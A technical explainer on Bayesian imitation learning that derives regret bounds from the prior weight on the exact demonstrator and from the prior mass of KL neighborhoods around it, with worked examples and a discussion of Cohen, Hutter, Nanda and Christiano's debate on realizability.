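# Bounding a Bayesian imitator's error by the prior mass near the demonstrator

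## What is a Bayesian imitator, and how does its prior limit its error?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to behave like a demonstrator by watching the demonstrator act. The system learns from a record of what the demonstrator did in each situation, without a reward to pursue. Engineers have applied the method to self-driving cars, helicopter flight and robotics. Language model pretraining is also imitation learning, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, call imitation the dominant paradigm for understanding language model training.

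A Bayesian imitator is an idealized system that learns to imitate a demonstrator. It starts with a set of candidate policies, each a complete hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, and gives each one a prior weight. It predicts the next action by averaging the candidates' predictions by weight, then shifts weight toward the candidates that predicted the action well. However long it runs, its total error is at most the negative logarithm of the prior weight on the true demonstrator.

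### Histories, policies and environments

At each time step $t$, the demonstrator takes an action $a_t$ and the environment responds with an observation $o_t$. The history $h_{<t}$ contains all actions and observations before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ maps any history to a probability distribution over the next action, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. The demonstrator is a policy $\pi^d$ and may be random. For example, a driver might pass an obstacle on the left or the right with probability 1/2 each. The environment $\mu$ can also be random. Its probabilities $\mu(o_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ depend on past actions, so a different driver would encounter different situations on the road.

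In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) work in this setting, where nothing ever resets and both the demonstrator and the environment may depend on the entire past. It is broader than the usual setting, where a task runs for a fixed number of steps and then restarts. One of their examples is a sales representative who emails potential clients and cannot restart a relationship that went wrong.

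The demonstrator $\pi^d$ is whatever policy produced the actions, mistakes included. Sriraman and colleagues study the harder problem of matching a clean expert from recordings of a noisy version of that expert. They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The guarantee below covers only imitation of $\pi^d$ itself, so it does not apply to that problem.

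### Log loss, KL divergence and regret

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the action the demonstrator took. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss is 0.01 nats if that probability was 0.99, 0.69 if it was 1/2, 4.6 if it was 0.01, and infinite if it was zero.

Even a perfect imitator of a random demonstrator has some log loss, because nobody can predict a coin flip. What matters is the extra loss from predicting with the wrong distribution. If actions come from $p$ and the imitator predicts with $q$, the expected extra loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

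$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. If the demonstrator answers "yes" with probability 2/3 and the imitator always predicts 50–50, the divergence is 0.057 nats per answer.

The divergence is asymmetric. It is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to something the demonstrator sometimes does, but it can be as low as $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41 nats, if the imitator puts a third of its probability on something the demonstrator never does. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that this mild penalty can produce a bad policy. When the available policies cannot represent two separate choices, the one that minimizes this divergence from the left-or-right driver spreads its probability across both sides and the middle, and hits the obstacle.

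Cumulative regret adds the extra loss up over all $n$ observed steps:

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{\pi^d(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\xi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}\right],$$

where $\xi$ is the imitator's prediction and the expectation runs over the histories that arise when the demonstrator acts. (Foster and colleagues and Sriraman and colleagues use "regret" for something else, the reward an imitator forgoes when it acts in the expert's place.)

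### The Bayes mixture

Let $\Pi$ be a finite or countable set of candidate policies, with prior weights $w(\pi) > 0$ that sum to 1. Write $\pi(a_{1:n})$ for the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the first $n$ actions, each given the history before it. The Bayes mixture is the weighted average

$$\xi(a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} w(\pi)\, \pi(a_{1:n}).$$

In practice the imitator predicts one action at a time, and the same mixture then takes the form

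$$\xi(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} w(\pi \mid h_{<t})\, \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}), \qquad w(\pi \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{w(\pi)\, \pi(a_{1:t-1})}{\xi(a_{1:t-1})}.$$

The posterior weight $w(\pi \mid h_{<t})$ is the plausibility of $\pi$ given the evidence so far. A candidate's weight rises when the candidate gave the latest action more probability than the mixture did, and falls when it gave less. Multiplying the one-step predictions together gives the average over whole sequences, so the two forms describe the same imitator.

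Nobody computes this sum directly over an enormous class, but training can approximate it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which each training sequence comes from a source picked at random according to the prior. A sufficiently expressive network that reaches the minimum average log loss then makes exactly the same predictions as the Bayes mixture, though real networks fall short of that minimum.

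### The exact-weight bound

The proof starts from the fact that a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Keep only the demonstrator's term, take logarithms, then average over the demonstrator's histories:

$$\xi(a_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w(\pi^d)\, \pi^d(a_{1:n})$$

$$\ln \frac{\pi^d(a_{1:n})}{\xi(a_{1:n})} \;\le\; -\ln w(\pi^d)$$

$$R_n \;\le\; -\ln w(\pi^d).$$

The opening inequality is called dominance. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the intuition that a hypothesis that predicts the data with certainty but has little prior weight still raises the mixture's probability slightly. The right-hand side of the bound does not depend on the number of steps $n$, so the average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter states the result for sequences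 over any finite alphabet and credits Ray Solomonoff's 1978 work for the binary case.

Dominance holds for every sequence of actions and every policy in the class, so the imitator's log loss always exceeds that of a candidate $\pi$ by at most $-\ln w(\pi)$. Only the final averaging step uses the assumption that the actions came from $\pi^d$.

Rearranging the formula for the posterior weight turns the inequality into an exact account:

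$$\ln \frac{\pi^d(a_{1:n})}{\xi(a_{1:n})} = \ln w(\pi^d \mid h_{<n+1}) - \ln w(\pi^d).$$

The extra loss so far equals the growth in the logarithm of the demonstrator's weight. That weight starts at $w(\pi^d)$ and can never exceed 1, so the total extra loss can never exceed $-\ln w(\pi^d)$. The bound is tight when the posterior weight approaches 1, because the total extra loss then approaches $-\ln w(\pi^d)$.

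### Why the environment drops out

The proof never mentioned the environment's probabilities. To see why it could ignore them, take the probability of a complete record, observations included, when policy $\pi$ acts:

$$P^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<n+1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\, \mu(o_t \mid h_{<t} a_t).$$

Compare the demonstrator with the imitator by dividing one such product by the other. Every factor of $\mu$ appears in both and cancels. What remains is a product of action probabilities, whose logarithm is a sum, and so

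$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\pi^d}_{\mu} \,\big\|\, P^{\xi}_{\mu}\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{h_{<t} \sim \pi^d}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^d(\cdot \mid h_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \xi(\cdot \mid h_{<t})\big)\Big] = R_n.$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence between two whole streams of events is the sum of the one-step divergences between the policies, averaged over the demonstrator's own histories. Hutter gives the version for pure prediction, where no environment responds, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. The cancellation appears across the imitation literature. Ke and colleagues use it to show that ordinary supervised learning on a demonstrator's actions minimizes this divergence, and *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) applies it to continuous control with Gaussian noise. In Foster and colleagues' analysis,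 the environment contributes only a term that is the same for every policy.

An imitator therefore needs no model of the world to predict what the demonstrator will do, and a chaotic environment does not increase the bound on its error. But the bound averages the error over histories that the demonstrator's actions help create, and once the imitator takes over, its own actions will shape the histories instead.

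### A class of 531,441 policies

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their theory with a travel agent who arranges restaurants for three clients. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star. For each client and each question, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Twelve probabilities with three possible values each give $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ candidate policies.

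Put equal weight on all of them. The bound on cumulative regret is then

$$-\ln \frac{1}{531{,}441} = 12 \ln 3 \approx 13.2 \text{ nats},$$

or about 19 bits, over the imitator's whole lifetime.

Cohen and colleagues simulate 32,768 steps. A client makes a request on three steps in eight, and the agent gives roughly 49,000 yes-or-no answers in total. If none of the twelve probabilities is 1, the agent's own randomness accounts for about 31,300 nats of log loss that no predictor could avoid. The Bayes mixture adds at most 13.2 nats to this, which is very little. An imitator that always predicted 50–50 would add about 2,780 nats, and that figure would keep growing as the run continued.

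For each question, the imitator's extra loss so far plus the most that can still follow equals $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats. Suppose a question's true yes-probability is 1/3. Before any evidence, the mixture gives "no" a probability of $(2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 1/3$. If the agent then answers no, the imitator loses 1.10 nats and a perfect predictor would have lost 0.41, so the extra loss is 0.69. The answer also doubles the weight on the truth from 1/3 to 2/3, so at most 0.41 nats of extra loss can still follow, which brings the total to 1.10.

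Because the total is finite, the imitator's prediction diverges from the agent's by more than 0.01 nats on at most 1,318 steps in expectation, even in an endless run.

The bound is small here mainly because it depends on the logarithm of $1/w(\pi^d)$. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator than a Bayes mixture. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading candidates gives to that action, and otherwise queries the demonstrator. Their bound on how much it queries grows at least in proportion to $1/w(\pi^d)$, and that factor alone is 531,441 in this example.

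### Averages and unlucky runs

The bound of 13.2 nats on the summed divergences holds on average over the demonstrator's histories, so the sum can exceed it on a single history. Suppose the imitator gives equal prior weight to two candidates: the true demonstrator, which flips a fair coin at every step, and one that always plays heads. The expected total divergence is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. But one run in 1,024 opens with ten heads, and the imitator is then almost sure that the demonstrator always plays heads. Its next prediction diverges from the fair coin by 3.1 nats, more than four times the bound on the expected total over all steps.

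*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a bound for such cases. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the summed divergences along the actual history stay below

$$e \cdot \ln\frac{6}{\delta} \cdot \left(\ln\frac{2}{\delta} - \ln w(\pi^d)\right).$$

For the travel agent, all but one run in a thousand stay below about 490 nats. This limit is far above 13.2 nats, but it still doesn't depend on the number of steps. Markov's inequality, a crude way to turn an average into a statement about rare cases, would give a much looser limit of 13,183 nats.

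### What the bound needs

The bound limits the error only if $w(\pi^d) > 0$, which means the exact demonstrator must be among the candidates. Learning theorists call this condition realizability. If the weight is zero, the right-hand side is infinite.

Hutter argues that realizability, the assumption that the class contains the demonstrator, is no serious constraint if the class is large enough. To make it large, Cohen and colleagues suggest including every program that computes a policy in linear time, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. If the demonstrator's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the imitator's error is then at most about 693 nats. But in the same paper, Cohen and colleagues, who include Hutter, concede that realizability is infeasible in many realistic settings, because a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the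 real one.

The two positions can be reconciled. A large enough class may well contain the demonstrator, but the bound is then roughly the length of an exact description of that demonstrator, including the precise value of every probability. This length is 19 bits for a travel agent with twelve parameters. Any realistic prior, however, gives a human's exact policy zero or almost zero weight, so we want a bound that also counts nearby policies.

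## Why does the exact demonstrator get almost no prior weight?

A human's exact policy can have little or no prior weight for three reasons. If the prior covers a continuum of policies, every exact policy has probability zero. If it covers a countable list of programs and favors short ones, a program that reproduces the human's policy exactly is so long that its weight is positive but extremely small. The human's policy may also not be on the list at all.

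### Continuous priors

Suppose each of the travel agent's twelve probabilities can be any number between 0 and 1, instead of just 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A draw from a smooth prior has zero chance of matching all twelve exactly, so $-\ln w(\pi^d)$ is infinite. Dominance, the inequality behind the exact-weight bound, fails here because a single point has a prior density but zero prior probability, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out.

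More data can't change this, because a policy with zero prior weight always has zero posterior weight. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) works through a simple case, which in imitation terms is a demonstrator who always says yes. The imitator starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$, the probability of a yes. After $n$ yeses in a row, the posterior probability that $\theta = 1$ is still zero, but the posterior probability that $\theta \ge 0.99$ is $1 - 0.99^{n+1}$, which exceeds 99% by the 500th yes.

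The imitator predicts well all the same. The probability it gives to the whole run of yeses is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^n \, d\theta = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

so its cumulative regret is $\ln(n+1)$, or 6.2 nats after 500 answers. The exact-weight bound is infinite here, but the actual error is small.

Computers store numbers to finite precision, which technically makes every class finite, but this doesn't help much. If a computer stores each of the travel agent's twelve probabilities in 32 bits, and the prior treats all stored values equally, the bound is $12 \times 32 \times \ln 2 \approx 266$ nats. With 64 bits it is 532 nats, though nobody could tell the two versions of the agent apart. In the 32,768-step simulation, the busiest client makes about 8,192 requests, enough to estimate each yes-probability to within roughly half a percentage point. Seven or eight bits are enough for that precision. The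 remaining bits loosen the bound and have almost no effect on the predictions.

### Program-length priors

Cohen and colleagues suggested a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Every program on its list gets a positive weight, but the size of that weight also matters. In a 2021 forum discussion of their work, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained that realizability, for a Bayesian, means that the bounds scale with the prior probability of the truth.

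The discussion followed *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Cohen announced the paper. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that the probability of the correct demonstrator is probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$. At that weight, the exact-weight bound is

$$10^{14} \times \ln 2 \approx 7 \times 10^{13} \text{ nats}.$$

Christiano didn't say where the exponent came from, but it may be a count of synapses, the connections between brain cells. *Artificial Stupidity* puts their number at around $10^{14}$, which gives $10^{14}$ bits at one bit each, and notes that some synapses can encode several bits. The true figure could also be much lower, since a program can exploit regularities in the brain. Christiano said later in the discussion that humans are compressible.

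A better prior could help only to a limited extent, because prior weights sum to 1 and so at most $2^k$ policies can each have a weight of $2^{-k}$ or more. If $10^{14}$ two-state synapses could produce $2^{10^{14}}$ different policies, no prior could give a typical one of them much more than $2^{-10^{14}}$. A prior can give real people's policies more weight only if those people share patterns that its designer can build in. Even then, an exact program has to get every probability exactly right in every situation the person might meet.

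### Demonstrators outside the class

The human may also be missing from Cohen and colleagues' list, which contains only programs that run in linear time. None is guaranteed to reproduce a person exactly. People's actions also depend on things that the history leaves out, such as how well they slept. Averaging over these influences still gives a well-defined policy, but probably not one that any program on the list computes exactly.

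Cohen's post argues that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator it models, which answers the familiar worry that a human is too large to fit inside the imitator. But the imitator still needs an exact match for the demonstrator.

Hutter shows that dominance still holds when the true policy is outside the class, if it is a weighted average of policies in the class. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two colleagues will handle every request, and the imitator never learns the result. If both colleagues' policies are in the class, the bound holds even if their average is not, with twice the smaller of their two prior weights in place of $w(\pi^d)$. A human who differs slightly from every candidate is a harder case, because that human's policy may not be a weighted average of the candidates.

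Enlarging the class of candidates makes it more likely to contain the human, but every added candidate takes prior weight from the others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* therefore advises choosing the smallest class that contains the truth, but nobody knows how to find that class for a human demonstrator.

### How the bound compares with a human lifetime

A bound of $7 \times 10^{13}$ nats might be acceptable if it were spread over enough actions, but a lifetime of speech supplies too few, even counting each word as an action. *Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 16,000 words a day. PsyPost's *Do women really talk more than men?* reports that a larger follow-up found lower averages, 13,349 for women and 11,950 for men. Even at 16,000 words a day, a person would speak about 470 million words in 80 years, so the bound would allow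 an average error of nearly 150,000 nats per word.

An imitator that learned nothing and guessed uniformly among 50,000 words would have a regret of at most $\ln 50{,}000 = 10.8$ nats per word, or about 5 billion nats over the lifetime. The exact-weight bound is true, but it is about 14,000 times larger than this, so we can't use it to tell whether the imitator has learned anything.

People do more than talk. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates human information throughput at about 10 bits per second. At that rate, 80 years of behavior carries $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, about 4,000 times less than Christiano's $10^{14}$.

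The estimate is contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts speech alone at about 39 bits per second, and reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the 10-bit limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Even so, a person would need to average about 40,000 bits per second, day and night, to produce $10^{14}$ bits in 80 years. Someone's muscle movements, recorded in fine detail, might conceivably reach that rate, but their speech or writing would not.

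Zheng and Meister also calculated that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit comfortably on a small thumb drive, Scientific American reports. If that's right, most of the $10^{14}$ bits probably describe details that the person's behavior would never reveal.

### Logarithms and powers of the weight

The exact-weight bound depends on $1/w(\pi^d)$ only through its logarithm. For some other learners, the bound grows with $1/w(\pi^d)$ itself or a power of it, so a tiny weight makes the bound far larger.

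One such learner predicts with only the single most probable candidate. Suppose there are 1,000 deterministic candidates with almost equal weights, and the truth has slightly less weight than the rest. Each of the 999 false candidates makes one mistake, each at a different step. If the learner happens to trust each false candidate just when it errs, it makes 999 mistakes before it reaches the truth. The Bayes mixture always listens to all the surviving candidates, and only one of them is wrong at any step. Its losses add up to

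$$\ln\frac{1000}{999} + \ln\frac{999}{998} + \dots + \ln\frac{2}{1} = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9 \text{ nats}.$$

*On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) reports that this exponential gap is unavoidable in general. Their later paper, *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, finds that the gap can appear even when every candidate is a coin with a fixed bias. In the coin example the error falls steadily from the start, but in another of their examples it stays large for about $1/w$ steps.

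The bound for Cohen and colleagues' query-asking imitator depends on the weight even more steeply. A candidate counts as leading if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all candidates at least as probable as itself. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of a query at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right).$$

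The right-hand side depends on $w(\pi^d)$ directly, through a factor of $1/w(\pi^d)$, and also through $\alpha$. The paper guarantees that the true demonstrator stays among the leading candidates with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^d)$, so $\alpha$ should be well below $w(\pi^d)$. If $\alpha$ is a thousandth of $w(\pi^d)$, the factor $\alpha^{-3}$ contributes three more powers of $1/w(\pi^d)$, and the bound grows as the fourth power.

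| Learner | What the bound limits | Growth | Travel agent, $w = 1/531{,}441$ | Human, $w = 2^{-10^{14}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes mixture | Cumulative regret | $\ln(1/w)$ | 13.2 nats | $7 \times 10^{13}$ nats |
| Single most probable candidate | Total squared error | $1/w$ | About $5 \times 10^5$, up to a constant | A number with 30 trillion digits |
| Query-asking imitator, $\alpha = w/1000$ | Sum of cubed query probabilities | $1/w^4$ | About $3 \times 10^{34}$ | A number with 120 trillion digits |

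The query bound is very loose even for the travel agent. In their simulations, Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$, which raises the bound to about $2 \times 10^{50}$, although the sum it bounds can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps in the run. The imitator queried on about 487 steps per run, averaged over 20 runs. Cohen and colleagues call the fourth-power dependence a weakness of their approach and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

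Their other guarantees have the same problem. Under one of them, an event that is very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose an action. With the simulation's settings, the upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator drops below 1 only if its probability under the demonstrator is less than about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$.

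All of these theorems assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues suggest that there may be interesting results for a class that contains only an approximation of the demonstrator, "but that is out of our scope here". Their proof doesn't extend to a neighborhood of policies because it relies on one exact policy staying among the leading candidates.

### Christiano's call for a tighter bound

Christiano's comment included an example meant to show that a cautious imitator can't avoid the dependence on $1/w(\pi^d)$. There are $N$ equally likely candidates, one correct and the rest harmful, and $N$ decisions to make. At one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the harmful candidates choose the same catastrophic action. At every other decision, exactly one harmful candidate differs from the rest, which all choose the right action. So at every decision one candidate disagrees with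 all the others, and it might be the correct one. To be safe, the imitator must query at all $N = 1/w(\pi^d)$ decisions.

A Bayes mixture would have a total extra loss of at most $\ln N$ in this example, but nearly all of it could come from the one catastrophic decision. A small cumulative regret is therefore a weaker guarantee than the one Cohen and colleagues wanted.

Christiano concluded that the field needs a result "that uses a tighter bound than just p(truth)", and expected this to also mean giving up realizability. Cohen agreed that the number of queries could be no better than $1/w(\pi^d)$ in this example, and said that the paper's bound was worse. But Cohen thought the example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world, where early data should quickly raise the weight on the truth. Christiano replied that a theorem would have to include that step. Cohen agreed, but suspected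 that formalizing it might just restate the informal argument as an extra assumption.

Kosoy sketched a different solution for deterministic humans, in which the number of queries depends mainly on the ratio of the harmful candidates' total prior mass to the weight on the truth. A tiny weight is tolerable if the harmful mass is comparably tiny. Christiano accepted the argument for that case, but gave significant probability to the ratio being $2^{100}$ or more.

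Hutter had already taken a step toward the tighter bound for plain prediction. If the class contains a policy $\hat\pi$ whose total KL divergence from the demonstrator never exceeds a constant $c$, then the cumulative regret is at most $-\ln w(\hat\pi) + c$, even if the exact demonstrator has no prior weight. But a realistic model of a human keeps making small errors, so its total divergence eventually exceeds any fixed $c$. At 0.001 nats per word, the divergence would reach about 470,000 nats over a lifetime of speech, which is still about 150 million times smaller than the bound from Christiano's estimate.

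## How does the prior mass of nearby policies bound the error?

A model of a human that is slightly wrong at every step can still limit the imitator's regret. The bound must allow for a mismatch that grows with the number of steps, and it should use the combined prior mass of all policies within that allowance rather than the weight of just one.

For any policy $\pi$, let $D_n(\pi)$ be its total KL divergence from the demonstrator over the $n$ observed steps, averaged over the demonstrator's own histories:

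$$D_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\pi^d(a_{1:n})}{\pi(a_{1:n})}\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^d(\cdot \mid h_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The KL neighborhood of radius $\varepsilon$ contains the policies whose divergence averages at most $\varepsilon$ nats per step:

$$B_\varepsilon = \{\pi : D_n(\pi) \le n\varepsilon\}.$$

The central theorem is that, for every $\varepsilon \ge 0$,

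$$R_n \;\le\; n\varepsilon - \ln w(B_\varepsilon).$$

The term $n\varepsilon$ accounts for the error from predicting with policies that are slightly wrong. The term $-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$ accounts for the error from having to find the neighborhood among all the candidates, and it replaces the $-\ln w(\pi^d)$ term from the exact-weight bound. A larger radius raises the first term and lowers the second.

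The imitator runs the same Bayes mixture as before. The radius $\varepsilon$ appears only in the analysis, so the bound holds for all radii at once, and we can use the one that gives the smallest bound.

### The proof

When the prior covers a continuum of policies, an integral replaces the sum in the Bayes mixture:

$$\xi(a_{1:n}) = \int \pi(a_{1:n})\, w(d\pi).$$

Pick any radius whose neighborhood $B$ has positive prior mass. (If the mass is zero, the bound is infinite and there is nothing to prove.) Probabilities are never negative, so dropping all the policies outside $B$ can only lower the integral:

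$$\xi(a_{1:n}) \;\ge\; \int_B \pi(a_{1:n})\, w(d\pi).$$

The prior inside $B$ adds up to $w(B)$ rather than 1. Divide it by $w(B)$ to get a proper probability distribution $w_B$ over the neighborhood, and put the factor back in front:

$$\ln \xi(a_{1:n}) \;\ge\; \ln w(B) + \ln \int_B \pi(a_{1:n})\, w_B(d\pi).$$

The next step is Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms means that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. If two equally weighted candidates give an action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their mixture gives it 0.5 and loses 0.69 nats. The candidates themselves lose 1.20 nats on average. Applied to the neighborhood, this gives

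$$\ln \xi(a_{1:n}) \;\ge\; \ln w(B) + \int_B \ln \pi(a_{1:n})\, w_B(d\pi).$$

Subtract both sides from $\ln \pi^d(a_{1:n})$ and average over the demonstrator's histories. The left side becomes the cumulative regret, and each policy's log ratio becomes its total divergence:

$$R_n \;\le\; -\ln w(B) + \int_B D_n(\pi)\, w_B(d\pi) \;\le\; -\ln w(B) + n\varepsilon.$$

The last inequality holds because every policy in $B$ has a total divergence of at most $n\varepsilon$, so their average does too.

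### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not require actions to be independent of one another. Sancetta (2012), in *Universality of Bayesian Predictions*, proves the theorem for sequences in which each outcome may depend on everything before it, and measures the neighborhood by total divergence rather than divergence per step. The theorem therefore applies unchanged to human demonstrators, whose memories can affect their later actions. For example, a sales representative who lost a client last month might write differently to every client this month.

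As with the exact-weight bound, this bound does not depend on the environment, provided the imitator does not influence what it is scored on. Haussler and Barron (1992), in *How Well do Bayes Methods Work for On-Line Prediction of {±1} values?*, make the same assumption for Bayesian prediction in general, and remark that their model suits weather forecasting better than learning to fly an airplane. An imitator that only watches the pilot meets this assumption because, like a weather forecaster, it does not affect what it predicts.

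The bound doesn't require realizability. The demonstrator can be missing from the candidates because the proof uses $\pi^d$ to generate the histories and to measure divergence, but never uses its weight. For the bound to be useful, though, the prior must put some mass close enough to the demonstrator.

The prior's shape far from the demonstrator is also irrelevant. *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* (2012) notes that time-averaged Bayesian predictions behave well under conditions on the prior's local properties alone.

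Two earlier bounds are special cases of this theorem. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the neighborhood contains only policies that match the demonstrator on every history the demonstrator can produce, so the theorem gives the exact-weight bound, or a slightly better one if several candidates match. Setting $n\varepsilon = c$ gives Hutter's bound for a candidate $\hat\pi$ with total divergence at most $c$, because the neighborhood then has at least the weight of $\hat\pi$.

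### One unknown probability

Suppose a demonstrator has two actions and chooses action 1 with probability 0.3 at every step. The imitator starts with a uniform prior on $[0, 1]$ for this probability, $\theta$, and watches 1,000 steps. The exact-weight bound is again infinite.

Near 0.3, the divergence per step grows with the square of the distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.3 \,\|\, \theta) \approx \frac{(\theta - 0.3)^2}{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}.$$

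The neighborhood is therefore an interval that extends about $\sqrt{0.42\,\varepsilon}$ on either side of 0.3, and its prior mass is the length of the interval. The bound becomes

$$R_{1000} \;\le\; 1000\,\varepsilon - \ln\left(2\sqrt{0.42\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Values of $\theta$ in the neighborhood | Cost of mismatch, $n\varepsilon$ | Cost of finding it, $-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$ | Bound in nats |
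|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.2994 to 0.3006 | 0.001 | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2935 to 0.3065 | 0.1 | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| 0.0005 | 0.286 to 0.315 | 0.5 | 3.54 | 4.04 |
| 0.005 | 0.256 to 0.347 | 5 | 2.39 | 7.39 |

The derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is $1000 - 1/(2\varepsilon)$, so the best radius is 0.0005 and the best bound is about 4.0 nats over all 1,000 steps. The bound isn't very sensitive to the radius, since a radius five times smaller raises it by only 0.4 nats.

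The result is similar for the demonstrator discussed earlier who always says yes. With 500 answers and a uniform prior, the neighborhood bound is 7.2 nats at the radius that minimizes it, and the actual regret is 6.2 nats.

### From twelve probabilities to a human

The travel agent's exact-weight bound grows with the precision of the stored probabilities, but the neighborhood bound doesn't. Suppose each true probability is 1/3 or 2/3, and allow half a nat of total mismatch on each of the twelve questions. Even for the busiest client, with about 8,192 requests, that allowance admits every value within half a percentage point of the truth, or about 1% of the prior. The bound is then at most

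$$12 \times (0.5 + 4.56) \approx 61 \text{ nats}$$

for the whole simulation, and it is the same for 32 bits, 64 bits or unlimited precision.

The gain for a human could be far larger. Over a lifetime of speech, a radius of 0.001 nats per word costs the same 470,000 nats of mismatch as before. To guarantee an average regret of 0.1 nats per word, the neighborhood needs a prior mass of at least about

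$$2^{-6.7 \times 10^7}.$$

If the prior halves with each extra bit of program length, one program of about 8 megabytes inside the neighborhood would be enough. An exact program would take 12.5 terabytes at Christiano's figure of $10^{14}$ bits. Nobody has shown that 8 megabytes can capture a person's speech this closely, but a realistic prior might meet this requirement.

### Resolvability and the history of the bound

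The smallest value of $n\varepsilon - \ln w(B_\varepsilon)$ over all radii is called the resolvability. In the one-probability example it is 4.0 nats. Some authors divide it by $n$ to get a bound on the average regret per step.

The idea developed over about a decade, mostly in the work of the statistician Andrew Barron. Barron (1987), in *Are Bayes Rules Consistent in Information?*, studied the estimate that a Bayesian gets by averaging candidate probability densities under the posterior. The 2012 paper on convergence rates bases its proof on Barron's calculations from that year. The neighborhood bound itself appears in a 1990 paper by Bertrand Clarke and Barron, according to *Locally Adaptive Bayesian Isotonic Regression using Half Shrinkage Priors* (2022), which restates it in the per-step form

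$$\frac{R_n}{n} \;\le\; \varepsilon - \frac{1}{n}\ln w(B_\varepsilon).$$

The 2022 paper applies the bound to a prior whose density has a sharp peak at zero. When the true value is zero, this prior puts more mass in small neighborhoods of the truth than a flat prior would, which lowers the bound.

Resolvability got its name in Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*. Klusowski, Kontoyiannis and Rush, in *Information Theory, Probability and Statistical Learning*, describe it as the best achievable trade-off between approximation error and model complexity. Barron and Cover worked with a list of candidates $q$, each with a description length $L(q)$, and defined the index of resolvability for a true distribution $p$ as

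$$\min_q \left[\frac{L(q)}{n} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right].$$

(The introduction printed in the journal mistakenly put the divergence in the formula's denominator, and *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* fixed this four months later.) If the description length is the negative log prior weight, $n$ times this index is the best bound that any single candidate can give.

A prior on a short list of values can give a good bound at first, even when the truth isn't on the list. Suppose the imitator in the one-probability example has only the travel agent's three values, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with equal weights. The closest value to the true 0.3 is 1/3, which diverges from it by 0.0025 nats per step. At 1,000 steps the bound is $2.5 + \ln 3 \approx 3.6$ nats, slightly better than the uniform prior's 4.0. By 100,000 steps the divergence has added up to 254 nats and the bound is about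 256, while the uniform prior's bound is only 6.3. The uniform prior's bound grows more slowly because it has mass arbitrarily close to 0.3, whereas the list has nothing closer than 1/3.

A continuous prior gives no weight to any single candidate, so the 1991 formula covers such priors only if a neighborhood replaces $q$. Sancetta calls the resulting theorem well known and credits it to a 1998 paper by Barron on the choice of priors.

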